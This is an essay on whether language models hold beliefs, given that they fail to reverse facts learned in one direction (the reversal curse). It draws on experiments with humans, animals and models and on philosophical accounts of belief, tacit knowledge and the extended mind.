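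Perhaps models learn facts the way people learn verse, as a sequence of words. Someone who understands "Uriah Hawthorne is the composer of 'Abyssal Melodies'" can reduce it to a person, a piece of music and a relation between them, which is closer to learning a pair. A model that treated the sentence as a long string would have a harder task. But length can't be the whole explanation, because Zhu, Huang and colleagues used sentences of only three tokens, and their models still did no better than chance when tested in reverse.

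### Names, and words that people recall but don't recognise

Most people have met someone whose job they could remember but whose name they couldn't. If they had heard the name first, they might have remembered the job easily. This one-way recall looks like a good human parallel to GPT-4's trouble naming Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son.

The cause is probably different. A name is an arbitrary label that nothing else about a person implies, so people find it hard to recall even if they learned it after the person's job. Models don't have this general difficulty with names. GPT-3 almost always gave the right name from a description when the description had come first in training. Its success depended on the order of the name and description in training, whereas the human difficulty seems to depend on the kind of thing people are trying to recall, as it did for those who learned adjectives and nouns.

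A person with a name on the tip of their tongue can't produce it but feels sure of knowing it, can reject wrong suggestions, and recognises the name as soon as someone says it. The memory is still there and still has effects. The results of Calderon and colleagues on Wikipedia facts look somewhat like this. GPT-3's results on invented people do not, because someone in that state would surely favour the right name over a random one.

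People can also fail to recognise a word that they can recall, which is called recognition failure. In *Remembering Remembering*, Arnold and Lindsay describe Tulving and Thomson's 1973 demonstration of it. Subjects studied target words alongside context words. They sometimes failed to recognise a target when it later appeared with a different context word, yet could recall it when shown the original one. Psychologists usually explain this by encoding specificity, the principle that retrieval works better the more closely the test resembles the conditions of learning.

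Arnold and Lindsay's own experiments show how much a change of cue can matter. Students learned words with two meanings, such as "palm", in the context of one meaning, then had to recall each word from its first and last letters and a context word. They succeeded 91% of the time when the context word was the original one ("hand") and 77% of the time when it suggested the other meaning ("tree"). On a second test with the original context words, they were much more likely to forget that they had already recalled a word if the first test had used its other meaning.

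The models that Lin and colleagues trained with the description first seem to have a similar problem, since they did well at free recall but not at multiple choice. If people can recall what they fail to recognise, doing badly at multiple choice doesn't show that the models' free answers are mere verbal habit.

The likeness is limited, though. Tulving and Thomson's subjects failed to recognise words when the original cue was missing, whereas the models failed even though the question contained the original cue, the description. The human task also concerned a past event, whether a word had been on the list, while the models only had to say who fitted the description.

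### Animals and infants

Many animals seem unable to reverse a learned pair. In a common test, an animal learns to choose shape B after seeing shape A. The experimenter then shows B and checks whether the animal chooses A from several options. In 1982 Sidman and colleagues found no evidence that monkeys or baboons could do this.

van Kerkoerle, Pape and colleagues (2025), in *Brain areas for reversible symbolic reference*, review similar results for bees, pigeons, macaques and chimpanzees. The chimpanzee Ai, famous for learning numerals and signs for colours and objects, at first had to learn each sign in both directions. A California sea lion and a beluga whale did reverse new pairs without being taught to, but long training on two-way pairs may have taught them the general idea.

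In one recent study, twenty baboons learned pairs of shapes to above 80% accuracy. When the order was reversed, their accuracy fell to 54%, where chance was 50%. They then learned the reversed pairs slightly better if each shape kept its original partner, which suggests that a little of the first training carried over. The same method would work for language models. If training on "A is B" helps at all in the other direction, a model should learn "B is A" from fewer examples than it needs to learn "B is C", where C is another name it has practised equally often.

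An animal might also reverse a pair in its head without acting on it, so van Kerkoerle and colleagues looked for signs of surprise in brain scans. For three days, they exposed 31 people and two macaques to pairs of a picture and a spoken nonsense word, with each pair always in the same order. During the scans, some pictures came with the wrong word, and a stronger response to wrong partners than to right ones meant the subject had learned the pairs. On a fifth of the trials, the pairs came in reverse order. Right and wrong partners were equally common on these trials, so they gave no extra training in the reverse direction.

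In people, wrong partners produced a stronger response in both orders, with no detectable difference between the two. The macaques showed no clear effect until after two more weeks of exposure, and then only in the learned order. A second experiment used pairs of images and gave three macaques rewards to make the images matter to them. The macaques learned the pairs within three days, but again in only one direction. People in this experiment rated the reversed pairs as almost as familiar as the originals, although they had seen the reversed pairs far less often.

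Of the experiments on people, this one is the most similar to the probability test on GPT-3. A model's surprise at a word can be defined as the negative logarithm of the word's probability, so comparing the probabilities of right and wrong names shows which have higher surprise. In the reverse direction, GPT-3's surprise was no higher for wrong names than for right ones, which matches the result for macaques rather than humans.

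The evidence about macaques comes from very few animals. The journal eLife's assessment of *Brain areas for reversible symbolic reference* calls this evidence "necessarily incomplete", partly because differences in learning and life experience between humans and macaques are hard to measure. The assessment calls the human evidence solid.

Other researchers doubt that the human ability is well established. A critical survey found that nearly all demonstrations of symmetry in people had either trained the backward pairing by accident or shown the two items at overlapping times. A reply to the survey describes an improved method. Behaviorist Book Club, a website that summarises research for behaviour analysts, reprints the reply's abstract and lists its finding as strongly positive. *Questioning robustness of a human proto-symbolic capacity* also examines how robust the ability is in people.

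The objection about overlap applies to Kahana's experiment, where both words of a pair were on the screen together and only the instruction to read from left to right gave them an order. But Kahana reports in his review that recall was about equal in both directions even when experimenters took great care to present the words one after the other.

Infants may be able to reverse pairs before they can speak. In an earlier study from the same laboratory as the brain scans, infants of four to five months learned to match made-up words to a picture of a lion or a fish, based on the pattern of repeated syllables in each word. Their brain activity showed surprise at wrong pairings whether the word or the picture came first. Critics consider this evidence insufficient.

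These findings are awkward for anyone who grants beliefs to animals but denies them to language models because of the reversal curse. If failing to reverse a pair rules out belief, it should also rule out the macaque's belief that a certain sound will follow a certain picture.

One could reply that the macaque has made no mistake, because its belief is about a sequence, and that people infer too much. The fact that a sound follows a picture doesn't imply that the picture will follow the sound, just as lightning's coming before thunder doesn't imply that thunder comes before lightning. This reply wouldn't work for a model that had learned that Hawthorne is the composer, because identity is symmetric.

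But perhaps the model, too, has only learned a sequence, namely which words tend to follow which, and that doesn't reverse either. A sceptic could accept this defence and add that the model then has expectations about text at most, and none about composers. To answer the sceptic, we would have to show that the model can use what it has learned for more than continuing text. People usually argue in the same way that an animal's expectations are beliefs, by showing that the animal can use them for more than one purpose.

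### Whether people have the reversal curse

The online post *The "Reversal Curse": you still aren't anthropomorphising enough* claims that the reversal curse is a normal result of salience, known in people as associative recall asymmetry. On this view, it would arise in any network of concepts, in a brain or a computer, and would not show a lack of logical skill.

Salience might help explain the results for celebrities, since Tom Cruise is far better known than his mother, but human memory may not favour the same direction. In the memory models that Kahana analysed, the better cue is the item with fewer other associations, because fewer associations compete with the right answer. For someone who has learned who Mary Lee Pfeiffer is, her name should be a good cue for her son because it has few other associations, whereas Cruise's name is also associated with dozens of films.

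Salience doesn't explain the results for invented people, because Berglund and colleagues found the effect whichever item came first in training. They acknowledged that people also find backward recall harder, but knew of no human ordering effect as stark as the models' complete failure. Experiments on word pairs support this contrast. Students in Kahana's study recalled more than half the words when tested backward, after seeing each pair no more than five times, while GPT-3 scored about zero on reverse questions after training on thirty versions of each fact.

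The learning conditions were very different, though. Kahana's students knew they might be tested in either direction and could rehearse for both. In a 1970 experiment by Wollen, Fox and Lowry, subjects read pairs aloud at one per second, which left little chance to rehearse. Partway through learning, those tested forward did better than those tested backward.

People also have both items in mind while they study a pair. Someone reading about Hawthorne can think "so that's who wrote it" and connect the music to the name. Later, they may work out the answer from a memory of reading the sentence. A model can reverse a fact in its prompt just as easily, but ordinary training on the sentence doesn't make it generate the reversed fact and learn from that. Some of the difference between people and models may come from what people do as they read rather than from how either stores what it learns.

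A fairer comparison would give people the sentences that Berglund and colleagues gave GPT-3. Volunteers could read about thirty invented celebrities, always name first and in many wordings, while checking the spelling or doing another task that discouraged rehearsal. A day later, they would take a surprise test, half with forward questions and half with reverse questions. People in the brain-scan experiments reversed pairs without being told to, which suggests that the volunteers would do better than chance on the reverse questions. If they instead scored near zero on those and well on the forward ones, people would show the reversal curse too, and anyone who thinks it rules out belief in models would have to say that it rules out belief in the volunteers.

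## Facts in the prompt and facts in the weights

A language model can easily reverse a fact stated in its prompt. Berglund and colleagues repeated their experiment on invented celebrities without any fine-tuning. They gave four sizes of GPT-3 three worked examples of the task, then a new statement in one order and a question in the other. The three larger models reversed every statement. The smallest, with 350 million weights, failed only on some of the statements that put the description first, reversing 96.67% of them. When GPT-3 had learned such statements through fine-tuning instead, it scored about zero on the reversed questions.

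The models can therefore read the sentence and write a name in answer to a description, so the reversal curse has some other cause. But the short prompt contains only one relevant statement, and the question repeats half of it. A model could find the matching half and copy the other half without grasping that Hawthorne and the composer are the same person. The smallest model's near-perfect score suggests that the task may require little more than this matching and copying.

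Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues set a harder test in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (2025). They either fine-tuned Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash on a dataset or put the dataset in its prompt, where they included only an eighth of the documents if the dataset was very large and repetitive. One dataset was the invented celebrities. Given a description of someone whose name had always come before the description, the model had to assign the right name a higher probability than three wrong ones, without seeing the four names listed. It was almost always right with the dataset in its prompt and almost always wrong after fine-tuning.

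The fine-tuned model did worse than guessing, which would have been right a quarter of the time, because it always preferred names it had practised producing in training, whatever the description. Its score therefore partly reflects this habit. Gemini 2.5 Flash failed even after practice with every name, which is better evidence that the reverse link is missing.

A long prompt makes the right statement harder to find, but a model can still copy from it. Copying doesn't work on another of the datasets, a set of a hundred comparisons between nonsense words. After "femp are more dangerous than glon", the model had to choose between "glon are less dangerous than femp" and "glon are more dangerous than femp". The wrong answer has the same words as the statement in a different order, while the right one needs the new word "less". Models still did better with the dataset in the prompt than after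 fine-tuning on it, though by a smaller margin. This advantage is some evidence that they do more than copy.

Scores also fell considerably when the researchers replaced the celebrities' names with nonsense. They suspect that models use a long prompt less well when its words mean little to them. A reasoner who relied only on the symmetry of identity would do equally well with any names, but people would probably also lose track of hundreds of sentences about nonsense names.

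Fine-tuning on a third dataset did produce some reversals above chance. The dataset described 110 categories of animals and objects, all with nonsense names, in 2,200 short articles. The model could probably reverse some facts by using related ones. For example, a model that has learned "birds include eagles" and "eagles have wings" can get from eagles to birds through wings. Premise 1 is therefore safest for isolated facts, such as who composed an invented piece of music.

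### Bringing the training text back

Several of the same researchers propose an explanation in *Latent learning* (Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues, 2025) for why a sentence is so much more useful in the prompt than in the training data. They start from old experiments in which rats that were neither hungry nor thirsty explored a maze and ignored the food and water in it. When the rats returned hungry or thirsty, they hurried to the right place. They had learned something that was of no use to them at the time, which psychologists call latent learning. The researchers propose that language models mostly fail to do this, because training changes the weights only in ways that help with the current task.

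Let x be a text, t a question about it and f(x, t) the right answer. Suppose a model trains on x with t and f(x, t), and could answer a different question, t′, if x were in the prompt. According to the proposal, the model will still generally fail to produce f(x, t′) without x in the prompt. If x is "Plato taught Aristotle", there are four cases.

| Question | Sentence in the prompt | Sentence only in training |
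|---|---|---|
| Who did Plato teach? | right | right |
| Who taught Aristotle? | right | usually wrong |

To test this, the researchers trained transformers from scratch on facts about 1,000 made-up entities. The training data contained 20,000 facts in the forward direction and the reversals of 99% of them, leaving out 200. One training sequence in eight showed facts in both directions together. The models recalled the forward facts and could reverse a fact given in the prompt, but they scored close to zero on the 200 missing reversals. A lack of examples of the pattern therefore doesn't explain the failure.

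Other models had a substitute for episodic memory, the memory of particular past experiences. Before each question, the researchers added several training texts to the prompt. At least one contained the relevant fact, and the others were chosen at random. These models did very well on the missing reversals. Adding only irrelevant texts made no substantial difference.

The models also had to learn to use the retrieved texts. When the researchers removed the training sequences that showed both directions together, the score with retrieval was only about 12%. A related experiment trained agents to find objects in mazes. Retrieved episodes helped them reach objects they had often passed but never had to look for in that maze. They still did much worse on these than on objects they had trained to find.

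In all these experiments, the researchers chose the relevant text themselves. They call this "oracle" retrieval and acknowledge that it avoids a difficult problem. A real memory would have to find "Plato taught Aristotle" when given only "Who taught Aristotle?" This is fairly easy with written documents, because a search for "Aristotle" finds the name wherever it appears in a sentence. Nobody can search a model's weights that way. Successful retrieval therefore doesn't show that the weights hold the fact in a form that works in both directions. The written sentence holds it in that form, and the model can use the sentence once it is in the prompt.

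Borazjanizadeh and McClelland (2025), in *Modeling Language as a Sequence of Thoughts*, built a model whose memory stores each sentence as a single vector instead of keeping the full text. The model uses up to 40 of these vectors when predicting the next sentence. In a test on fathers and sons, it learned substantially faster than a comparable version of GPT-2 to give the reversed statement a higher probability. But the memory holds only recent sentences, so it is closer to a prompt than to knowledge stored in the weights.

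### Having a belief and being ready to form one

In 1994 the philosopher Robert Audi distinguished dispositional beliefs from dispositions to believe. A woman at her desk believes that her office closes at six, even while she is thinking about something else. This is a dispositional belief, one she already holds and can bring to mind. A clock on the wall behind her shows ten past four. If she turned round, she would immediately believe that it was ten past four, but until then she has only a disposition to believe it.

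A model's ability to reverse what it reads in a prompt is primarily a disposition to form beliefs, if it has beliefs at all. Suppose a model has never trained on anything about Uriah Hawthorne. If it reads that Hawthorne is the composer of "Abyssal Melodies", it will answer "Hawthorne" when asked who composed the piece. If it reads instead that Daphne Barrington is the composer, it will answer "Barrington". The model has both dispositions before it reads either statement, and it would be absurd to conclude that it already believes both.

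A model fine-tuned on the sentence about Hawthorne is a harder case, because it can supply the sentence itself. If asked what Hawthorne is known for, it writes that he composed "Abyssal Melodies". If then asked who composed the piece, it can use the answer it just wrote to name him. The blog post *Is the Reversal Curse a generalization problem?* reports that GPT-3.5 could easily name Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son if the prompt first stated who Tom Cruise's mother was.

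A model that recites a fact and then reverses it gets the information from its own weights, whereas the woman at her desk would have to get the time from the clock. Her belief that the office closes before midnight may be a better comparison. She has probably never thought about it, but it follows immediately from what she has stored, and many representationalists say that people tacitly believe such things. Going from "A is B" to "B is A" is among the easiest inferences, so perhaps a model that has stored the first tacitly believes the second.

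This works only if the stored sentence is recalled. Asking the woman whether the office closes before midnight reminds her of the closing time, because the question mentions the office. Asking the model who composed "Abyssal Melodies" gives it only a description. In training, it learned to continue from Hawthorne's name to the description, so nothing in the question prompts it to recite the sentence. To begin reciting, it would have to write "Uriah Hawthorne", which is already the answer. It can instead find the answer by generating names and checking each one, but a long search is hardly the quick derivation that tacit belief is supposed to need. Calderon and colleagues suggest that what looks like hidden knowledge in a model may be this restricted kind of recall, which works best when the question resembles the conditions of training.

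A model can also reverse facts before anyone asks about them. In the fine-tuning experiments, Lampinen and colleagues had a language model read the training texts and write down what followed from them, including reversals. They added these inferences to the training data, and the fine-tuned model did about as well on the celebrities as a model with the dataset in its prompt. In Audi's terms, the model had used its disposition to draw the conclusion, and training had stored the result. People may do something similar when they think about a sentence as they read it.

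Someone who counts "A is B" and "B is A" as two beliefs can say that the model had the first belief and a disposition to form the second before the extra training, and had both beliefs afterwards. Someone who accepts premise 2 thinks there is only one belief, and could say that the model had it all along and that the extra training gave the model a new way to access it. Audi's distinction doesn't settle which description is right, but it does show that a model's ability to reverse facts in the prompt is not enough to establish that it has beliefs about facts absent from the prompt.

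### What the believer is

So far "the model" has sometimes meant the weights alone and sometimes the weights together with the prompt. The difference matters when we ask what the model believes. In *Talking About Large Language Models*, Shanahan (2022) warned that words such as "knows" and "believes" encourage people to see the systems built around language models as more human-like than they are. Even someone who shares this concern can ask whether these words, if they applied, would describe the weights alone or the weights together with the prompt.

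If we attribute beliefs to the trained model as it is before it receives a prompt, then text in the prompt is something it encounters, like a newspaper a person reads. Its ability to reverse facts stated in that text shows what it can learn from reading, but doesn't help us decide whether it believes the facts it can recall from its weights in only one direction.

In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, the philosopher David Chalmers argues that we talk to a virtual entity tied to the memory of a particular conversation, rather than to an abstract model or a piece of hardware. He attributes "quasi-beliefs" to this entity, a term that leaves open whether they are real beliefs.

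On this view, two conversations with the same model can involve different beliefs. Suppose one user asks GPT-4 who Tom Cruise's mother is and gets the right answer, Mary Lee Pfeiffer. Both names are now in the conversation, so the entity in it can also say who Pfeiffer's son is. Another user starts by asking who Pfeiffer's son is and gets no answer. The weights are the same, but only the first entity has a belief it can use in both directions. It loses this advantage when its conversation ends.

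Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, objects that Chalmers focuses on the mechanics of these exchanges and leaves out phenomenology, the study of what experience is like. The omission matters less for beliefs such as who someone's mother is, since people hold most of their beliefs without experiencing anything in particular.

Another objection is that a single conversation may involve several language models, so, Jonathan Birch argues, no single mind can be identified with the character a user seems to be talking to. Keeling and Street (2026), in *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, argue against Birch's view that such characters are merely projections in the user's mind. If they are right, a character's knowledge could be uneven. Whichever model answers next can use a fact written in the conversation, but a fact stored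 only in one model's weights would become unavailable when another model took over.

### Otto's notebook

The largest candidate is the model together with documents it can look up. The best-known argument for including such documents is in *The Extended Mind* (Clark and Chalmers 1998). In the paper's example, Inga wants to see an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street, and walks there. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, writes down everything he learns in a notebook that he always carries. He looks up the address in it and walks there too. Inga believed that the museum was on 53rd Street before she searched her memory. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto also believed it before he opened his notebook, because the notebook plays the same role in his life that memory plays in hers.

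Clark and Chalmers list four features of Otto's case. He rarely acts without consulting the notebook when it is relevant, he can get the information easily, and he automatically accepts what he finds. The information is also there because he accepted it in the past, though they are less sure that this fourth feature is necessary for belief.

They write that the internet would probably fail several of these tests for most people. It would probably fail them for a language model too. A file of notes that a system writes for itself and reads before every answer does much better. It is also the sort of memory that led Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini to attribute beliefs to language agents. If the file contains the sentence "Tom Cruise's mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer", a search for "Pfeiffer" will find it and the model can reverse it. The whole system then has a belief it can use in both directions,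 even if the model's weights store the fact in only one direction or store nothing about Cruise.

A common objection is that Otto believes only that the museum's address is in his notebook, and doesn't believe that the museum is on 53rd Street until he reads it. This treats the notebook like the clock behind the woman's desk. Clark and Chalmers reply that the objection adds a needless step to every explanation of what Otto does, just as explaining Inga's walk by her beliefs about her own memory would. Their reply suits a system that always reads its notes, but is less convincing for a chatbot that searches only occasionally. Clark and Chalmers say that if they often answered "I don't know" without checking a personal organiser, its contents would less clearly count as their beliefs.

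Critics also point out that Otto has to see the page, whereas Inga remembers. Clark and Chalmers answer that this assumes the notebook is outside Otto's mind, which they dispute. The contrast between seeing and remembering is harder to draw for language models. A retrieved document, a user's question and the model's own earlier words all reach the model as text in the prompt, so there is no separate channel for perception.

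The philosopher Brie Gertler separates two parts of the argument, one about processing outside the brain and a more contentious one about particular beliefs. Someone could accept only the first, and so count searching a file as part of how an AI system thinks without counting the sentences in the file among its beliefs.

In a comment on *The Inga-Otto Thought Experiment*, Daniel Weiskopf argues that information in a person's memory becomes a belief only when they endorse it. A language model can reverse a sentence from a novel as easily as one from an encyclopedia. This shows that the model can use the sentence, but not that it accepts the sentence as true.

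Even if we accept the notebook argument, not every notebook gives two-way access. Suppose that Otto also carries a printed telephone directory, arranged by name. He can quickly find Smith's number, but if he has only the number, he must read page after page to find out whose it is. The directory contains one fact about Smith, filed under the name, and few people would say that it lacks a second. If Otto believes what is in the directory, it is natural to say that he has one belief with one-way access. A model that tries one name after another is doing something similar to Otto reading through the pages.

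Clark and Chalmers use Inga's friend Lucy to consider how poor access to information can be before we stop speaking of belief. Lucy's memory is only weakly connected to the rest of her mind, but she still believes that the museum is on 53rd Street as long as she can get at the information. If she had to struggle for it and often failed, they would be more reluctant to say so. Gemini's search through invented celebrities, which usually ended without the right name, looks like that kind of struggle. GPT-5 is closer to Lucy when it thinks about Wikipedia facts, since it answers reverse questions almost as well as forward ones. For cases in between, Clark and Chalmers allow that there may be no definite answer, or that the answer may depend on the standards of whoever is asking.

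## Whether a belief must be available for inference

According to premise 3, a state that appears under only one kind of prompt is not a belief. The best argument for this premise comes from philosophers who wanted to distinguish beliefs from other states that carry information in a person's head.

Stich (1978), in *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States*, considers a speaker who can tell immediately whether a sentence is grammatical but can't say how. Her mind presumably stores something like rules of grammar, which help produce her judgement, yet few people would say she believes the rules. Stich calls such states subdoxastic, or below the level of belief, and sets them apart from beliefs for two reasons. People can normally report their beliefs, but not these rules. Beliefs are also "inferentially promiscuous", meaning that almost any belief can help lead to almost any other, given suitable further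 beliefs.

Suppose a linguist believes a rule of grammar, and also believes that if this rule is correct, Noam Chomsky is seriously mistaken. The linguist will probably conclude that Chomsky is mistaken. An ordinary speaker who accepts the same conditional won't draw that conclusion, even if her mind stores the same rule. The rule helps her understand speech and judge sentences, but she can't use it in the rest of her reasoning.

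Gareth Evans made a similar point in 1981 with an example that *How Can the Theory of Meaning be a Philosophical Project?* (Wright, 1986) restates. After a food makes a rat sick, the rat avoids it. The rat uses this information only to avoid the food, though we might casually say it believes the food is poisonous. A person with this belief might avoid the food, keep it away from their family, eat a little every day to build up resistance, or eat enough to fall ill and escape an obligation. Evans concluded that a belief can serve indefinitely many projects, depending on what else the believer thinks and wants, and that the rat has only a disposition to avoid the food.

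A fact that a model has learned in one order can look like one of these locked states. Suppose a model has learned, from texts that put the name first, that Uriah Hawthorne is the composer of "Abyssal Melodies". It then reads that the composer of "Abyssal Melodies" was born in Leeds, and a user asks for the composer's name. Anyone who believed that Hawthorne wrote the piece would name him. The model would not, because it has only the description, which doesn't lead it to recall the name. The same would happen if it read about the composer's age or debts, so the model can't use the fact in any inference that starts from the description alone.

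A model may also fail to apply new evidence to a fact it has learned. Stich points out that people can acquire a belief in many ways, such as hearing it from someone they trust or reading it off an instrument. If further training taught the model that the composer of "Abyssal Melodies" is Daphne Barrington, it might still say that Hawthorne is known for composing the piece, just as edited models often change their answer in only one direction. Gary Marcus raises a broader form of this worry when he complains that language models are "pointillistic".

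### What a one-way fact can still do

The comparison with grammar fails under Stich's own test. The conditional in that test states the whole fact, so in Hawthorne's case it would include his name. A model that reads "If Hawthorne is the composer of 'Abyssal Melodies', the festival gave its prize to the wrong person" can recall what it learned about Hawthorne and draw the conclusion. But the speaker won't recognise the grammatical rule as one she follows, even when someone states it to her in full.

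The key factor for the model is whether the name appears anywhere in its input. These examples all depend on the fact that Hawthorne is the composer.

| The model reads | The user asks | Where the name appears |
|---|---|---|
| "Abyssal Melodies" is in D minor. | Has Hawthorne written anything in D minor? | In the question |
| The composer of "Abyssal Melodies" was born in Leeds. | Where was Hawthorne born? | In the question |
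| If the composer of "Abyssal Melodies" is Hawthorne, the wrong person won. | Did the wrong person win? | In the text |
| The composer of "Abyssal Melodies" was born in Leeds. | Who was born in Leeds? | Nowhere |

One-way storage would explain a failure only in the last case. The model might fail in the others because it has to recall one fact and combine it with another, which may be hard to do without writing the recalled fact down. But there is some evidence that a model can use a one-way fact for more than recitation. In the experiment on fathers and sons, models that had read only "A is the father of B" could often say who A's son was.

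Lin and colleagues' results give less support for attributing belief when models learned a fact with the description first. The models could usually name the right person without being given options, but could not pick the name from four options. Choosing from a short list is one of the simplest further uses of a fact, and a state that doesn't allow it is rather like the rat's aversion. Premise 3 is a weaker reason to deny that the models believed facts learned with the name first, because they could use those facts both to answer freely and to choose.

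Stich admits that people don't draw every inference that logic allows, and that some inferences may be psychologically impossible. This leaves open how many inferences a state must support to count as a belief. *Against Intellectualist Theories of Belief* uses this point against Stich, arguing that the states people express in words and those that show up only in behaviour both meet such standards imperfectly, so they are equally good candidates for belief. If so, a gap in what a model can infer from a state is not enough to show that the state isn't a belief.

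John Campbell objected to Evans that some ordinary knowledge, such as knowing the plot of *Bleak House*, seems to serve few projects. Wright replied that the number of projects a person actually has matters less than whether the knowledge would explain different behaviour if the person's other beliefs and desires were different. Someone who knows the plot might tell it to a friend, keep quiet to avoid spoiling it, or lie about it to a rival.

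A chat model's knowledge of who Tom Cruise's mother is meets this standard fairly well. A capable model will use the same information differently when a user asks for her name in French, a quiz question about her, or a deliberately false answer that a fan would spot. The user's instructions take the place of the desires in Evans's example, though a critic might insist that a believer needs desires of its own.

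A critic might also say that the model has many separate habits, each tied to a kind of request, and no single state that serves them all. To test for this, Evans imagined a language with ten names and ten predicates, which make 100 sentences. One speaker might understand these through 100 separate dispositions, and another through twenty states, one for each word. Both would understand the same sentences but learn and forget them differently. If a speaker who forgets one sentence also tends to forget the others that share a word with it, that is evidence that the same state is used to understand many sentences.

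When Meng and colleagues edited a stored fact about a subject in GPT-2 XL, the new answer became more probable than the old one in nearly all reworded prompts. This suggests that forward answers to differently worded prompts depend on a common state, although a strong edit might also override several separate states.

### Looking for beliefs inside a model

Some philosophers have proposed standards for belief specifically for language models. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) doubt that behaviour alone will reveal stable beliefs in these systems, so they look for internal representations of truth. One way to find them is with a probe, a small separate model that uses a language model's internal activity while processing a sentence to estimate whether the language model treats that sentence as true. Herrmann and Levinstein set four requirements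 for a representation to count as belief-like, and a representation can meet each to a greater or lesser degree.

The first requirement is accuracy, meaning that the probe's readings should mostly be right about sentences on which we would expect the model to have true beliefs. A fact learned in one order might pass this test in either order, because a probe is applied to complete sentences. For example, "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne" includes the composer's name, from which the model can recall the piece.

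Coherence is a more demanding requirement, under which rewording a sentence without changing its meaning should not change the belief that researchers extract. In Herrmann and Levinstein's example, a cup to the right of a dog should get the same reading as a dog to the left of a cup. These are a relation and its converse, but one-way recall doesn't necessarily violate the requirement, because a model that can't produce Hawthorne's name from the description might still treat both sentences about him as true when it reads them. To test this, researchers could train a probe on well-known facts and then use it on invented facts that the model had learned in one order. If the readings were the same for both orders, the stored fact would be coherent in this sense despite the reversal curse.

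If the readings differed, a faulty probe might be the cause. In earlier work, Herrmann and Levinstein tested probes that had been over 80% accurate on statements of common facts. Accuracy fell to between 40% and 60% when the test included sentences with "not". The probes had apparently detected something that correlated with truth in the original sentences, rather than truth itself.

Uniformity requires the same way of reading beliefs to work across different subjects, such as cities and numbers. It concerns how a model represents truth in general, so a single fact can't pass or fail it. Other researchers found that models represented truth differently in positive and negated statements about cities, which is weak evidence against uniformity. Herrmann and Levinstein treat this requirement as partly practical, because a uniform representation is easier for us to find and interpret. The requirement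 therefore gives us little reason to deny that a model has a belief.

The last requirement, use, is the closest to premise 3. The model should tend to rely on the representation, in a way appropriate to belief, when it works out what to write. Suppose a model advises a user to take an umbrella in the rain, and researchers then shift its internal state for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards false. If it now recommends a newspaper, it was probably using that state. The editing experiments provide similar evidence for facts about a named subject, because changing the stored fact changes the answers. A one-way fact meets this requirement only when the name is available, not when the model has just the description.

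Herrmann and Levinstein hold that the better a representation meets the four requirements, the more useful it is to treat it as belief-like. Premise 3 turns this scale into a sharp cut-off, but the requirements themselves don't imply that a fact the model can recall in only one direction falls below it.

### Falling short of a standard

A model that treats "A is B" and "B is A" differently is incoherent, but it may still have beliefs. Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, distinguish being arational from being irrational. A toaster is arational because standards of rationality don't apply to it, whereas a person with contradictory beliefs is irrational because the standards do apply and the person falls short of them. Only something with beliefs can be irrational in this way, so a model's incoherence may be a sign that it has beliefs but doesn't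 meet those standards.

Hofweber and colleagues argue that whether a model has beliefs depends on what its training aims at. A belief is defective if it is false, however useful it may be. If a model is trained only to predict text, its internal states are defective when they lead to bad predictions, and a false representation that improves prediction is not defective. Such a model therefore doesn't generally have beliefs. It also has no general obligation to be coherent, since the text it models is full of contradictions. Further training that rewards truthful answers can give the states a new purpose and turn them into beliefs, to which coherence norms then apply.

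On this view, GPT-3's state about Hawthorne was probably not a belief, because the researchers had trained it only to predict their texts. A model that had learned the fact in both orders through the same kind of training would probably lack the belief too. GPT-4 was a chatbot further trained with human feedback, and it still showed the reversal curse. So the feature that Hofweber and colleagues consider most important for belief is independent of whether a model can reverse what it has learned.

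They also propose a way to measure how strongly a model believes a proposition p. They ask it whether p is the case, add up the probabilities of all the ways it might say yes, and do the same for all the ways it might say no. The strength of the belief, or credence, is

cr(p) = as(p) / (as(p) + ds(p)),

where as(p) is the total probability of assent and ds(p) the total probability of dissent. If a model says yes with probability 0.6, says no with probability 0.2 and otherwise avoids the question, its credence is 0.75. The question states p in full, so a model can have a high credence in a fact that it would fail to recall if given only the description.

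Hofweber and colleagues use an argument from the philosopher James Joyce to explain why credences should be coherent in a model that aims at truth. We can apply a simple version to the two sentences about Hawthorne. Suppose a model gives a credence of 0.8 to "Hawthorne is the composer" and 0.2 to "the composer is Hawthorne". Its inaccuracy, or Brier score, is the sum of the squared distances between its credences and the truth, counting truth as 1 and falsehood as 0. If Hawthorne is the composer, the score is

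(1 − 0.8)² + (1 − 0.2)² = 0.68.

If he isn't, the score is again 0.68. Lower scores are better, and a credence of 0.5 in both sentences would score 0.5 in either case. The model would therefore be more accurate overall if it gave both sentences that credence.

This is a reason for a model to make its credences consistent, but not a reason to think that a model that fails to do so has no credences. Hofweber and colleagues add that an inconsistency in today's models is hard to interpret, because it might reflect either a failure of rationality or faithful learning from inconsistent text. The second explanation is less plausible for the invented celebrities, since the fine-tuning texts about them didn't contradict one another.

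### Accepting what follows

Some definitions of knowledge include a much stronger form of premise 3. Fierro and colleagues formalise one that requires what they call belief+. A model has belief+ in p only if it believes p, believes everything that follows logically from p, and believes nothing that implies that p is false. They count a model as believing a proposition in the ordinary sense if it has high confidence in the proposition compared with the alternatives.

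If a belief must be available for inference, a fact that a model can recall in only one direction fails the test. "The composer is Hawthorne" follows from "Hawthorne is the composer", but when GPT-3 was given the description, it assigned the right name no higher a probability than a random name. People often fail this test too. Someone who believes that a theatre has 391 seats may well not believe that the number of seats is 17 times 23 until they have done the multiplication, even though it follows.

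An example from Fierro and colleagues shows how strict the definition is. When they asked Meta's Llama-3 about platypuses, it answered that platypuses are mammals, that platypuses lay eggs and that mammals do not lay eggs. The last two answers imply that platypuses are not mammals, so on this definition the model doesn't know that they are. Many people would probably give the same three answers, and we would normally say that they know platypuses are mammals but have forgotten an exception to a rule about mammals.

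A looser definition, based on the work of J. L. Austin, requires only that a model probably accepts the relevant consequences of what it knows. Llama-3 passes this test. Whether a one-way fact passes depends on which consequences are relevant, and Fierro and colleagues allow that this could mean relevant to the fact itself or to some task. The reversal of "Hawthorne is the composer" is about as relevant to that fact as anything could be. But a model may not need the reversal to write a short biography of Hawthorne, while it will need it to write programme notes for a concert of "Abyssal Melodies".

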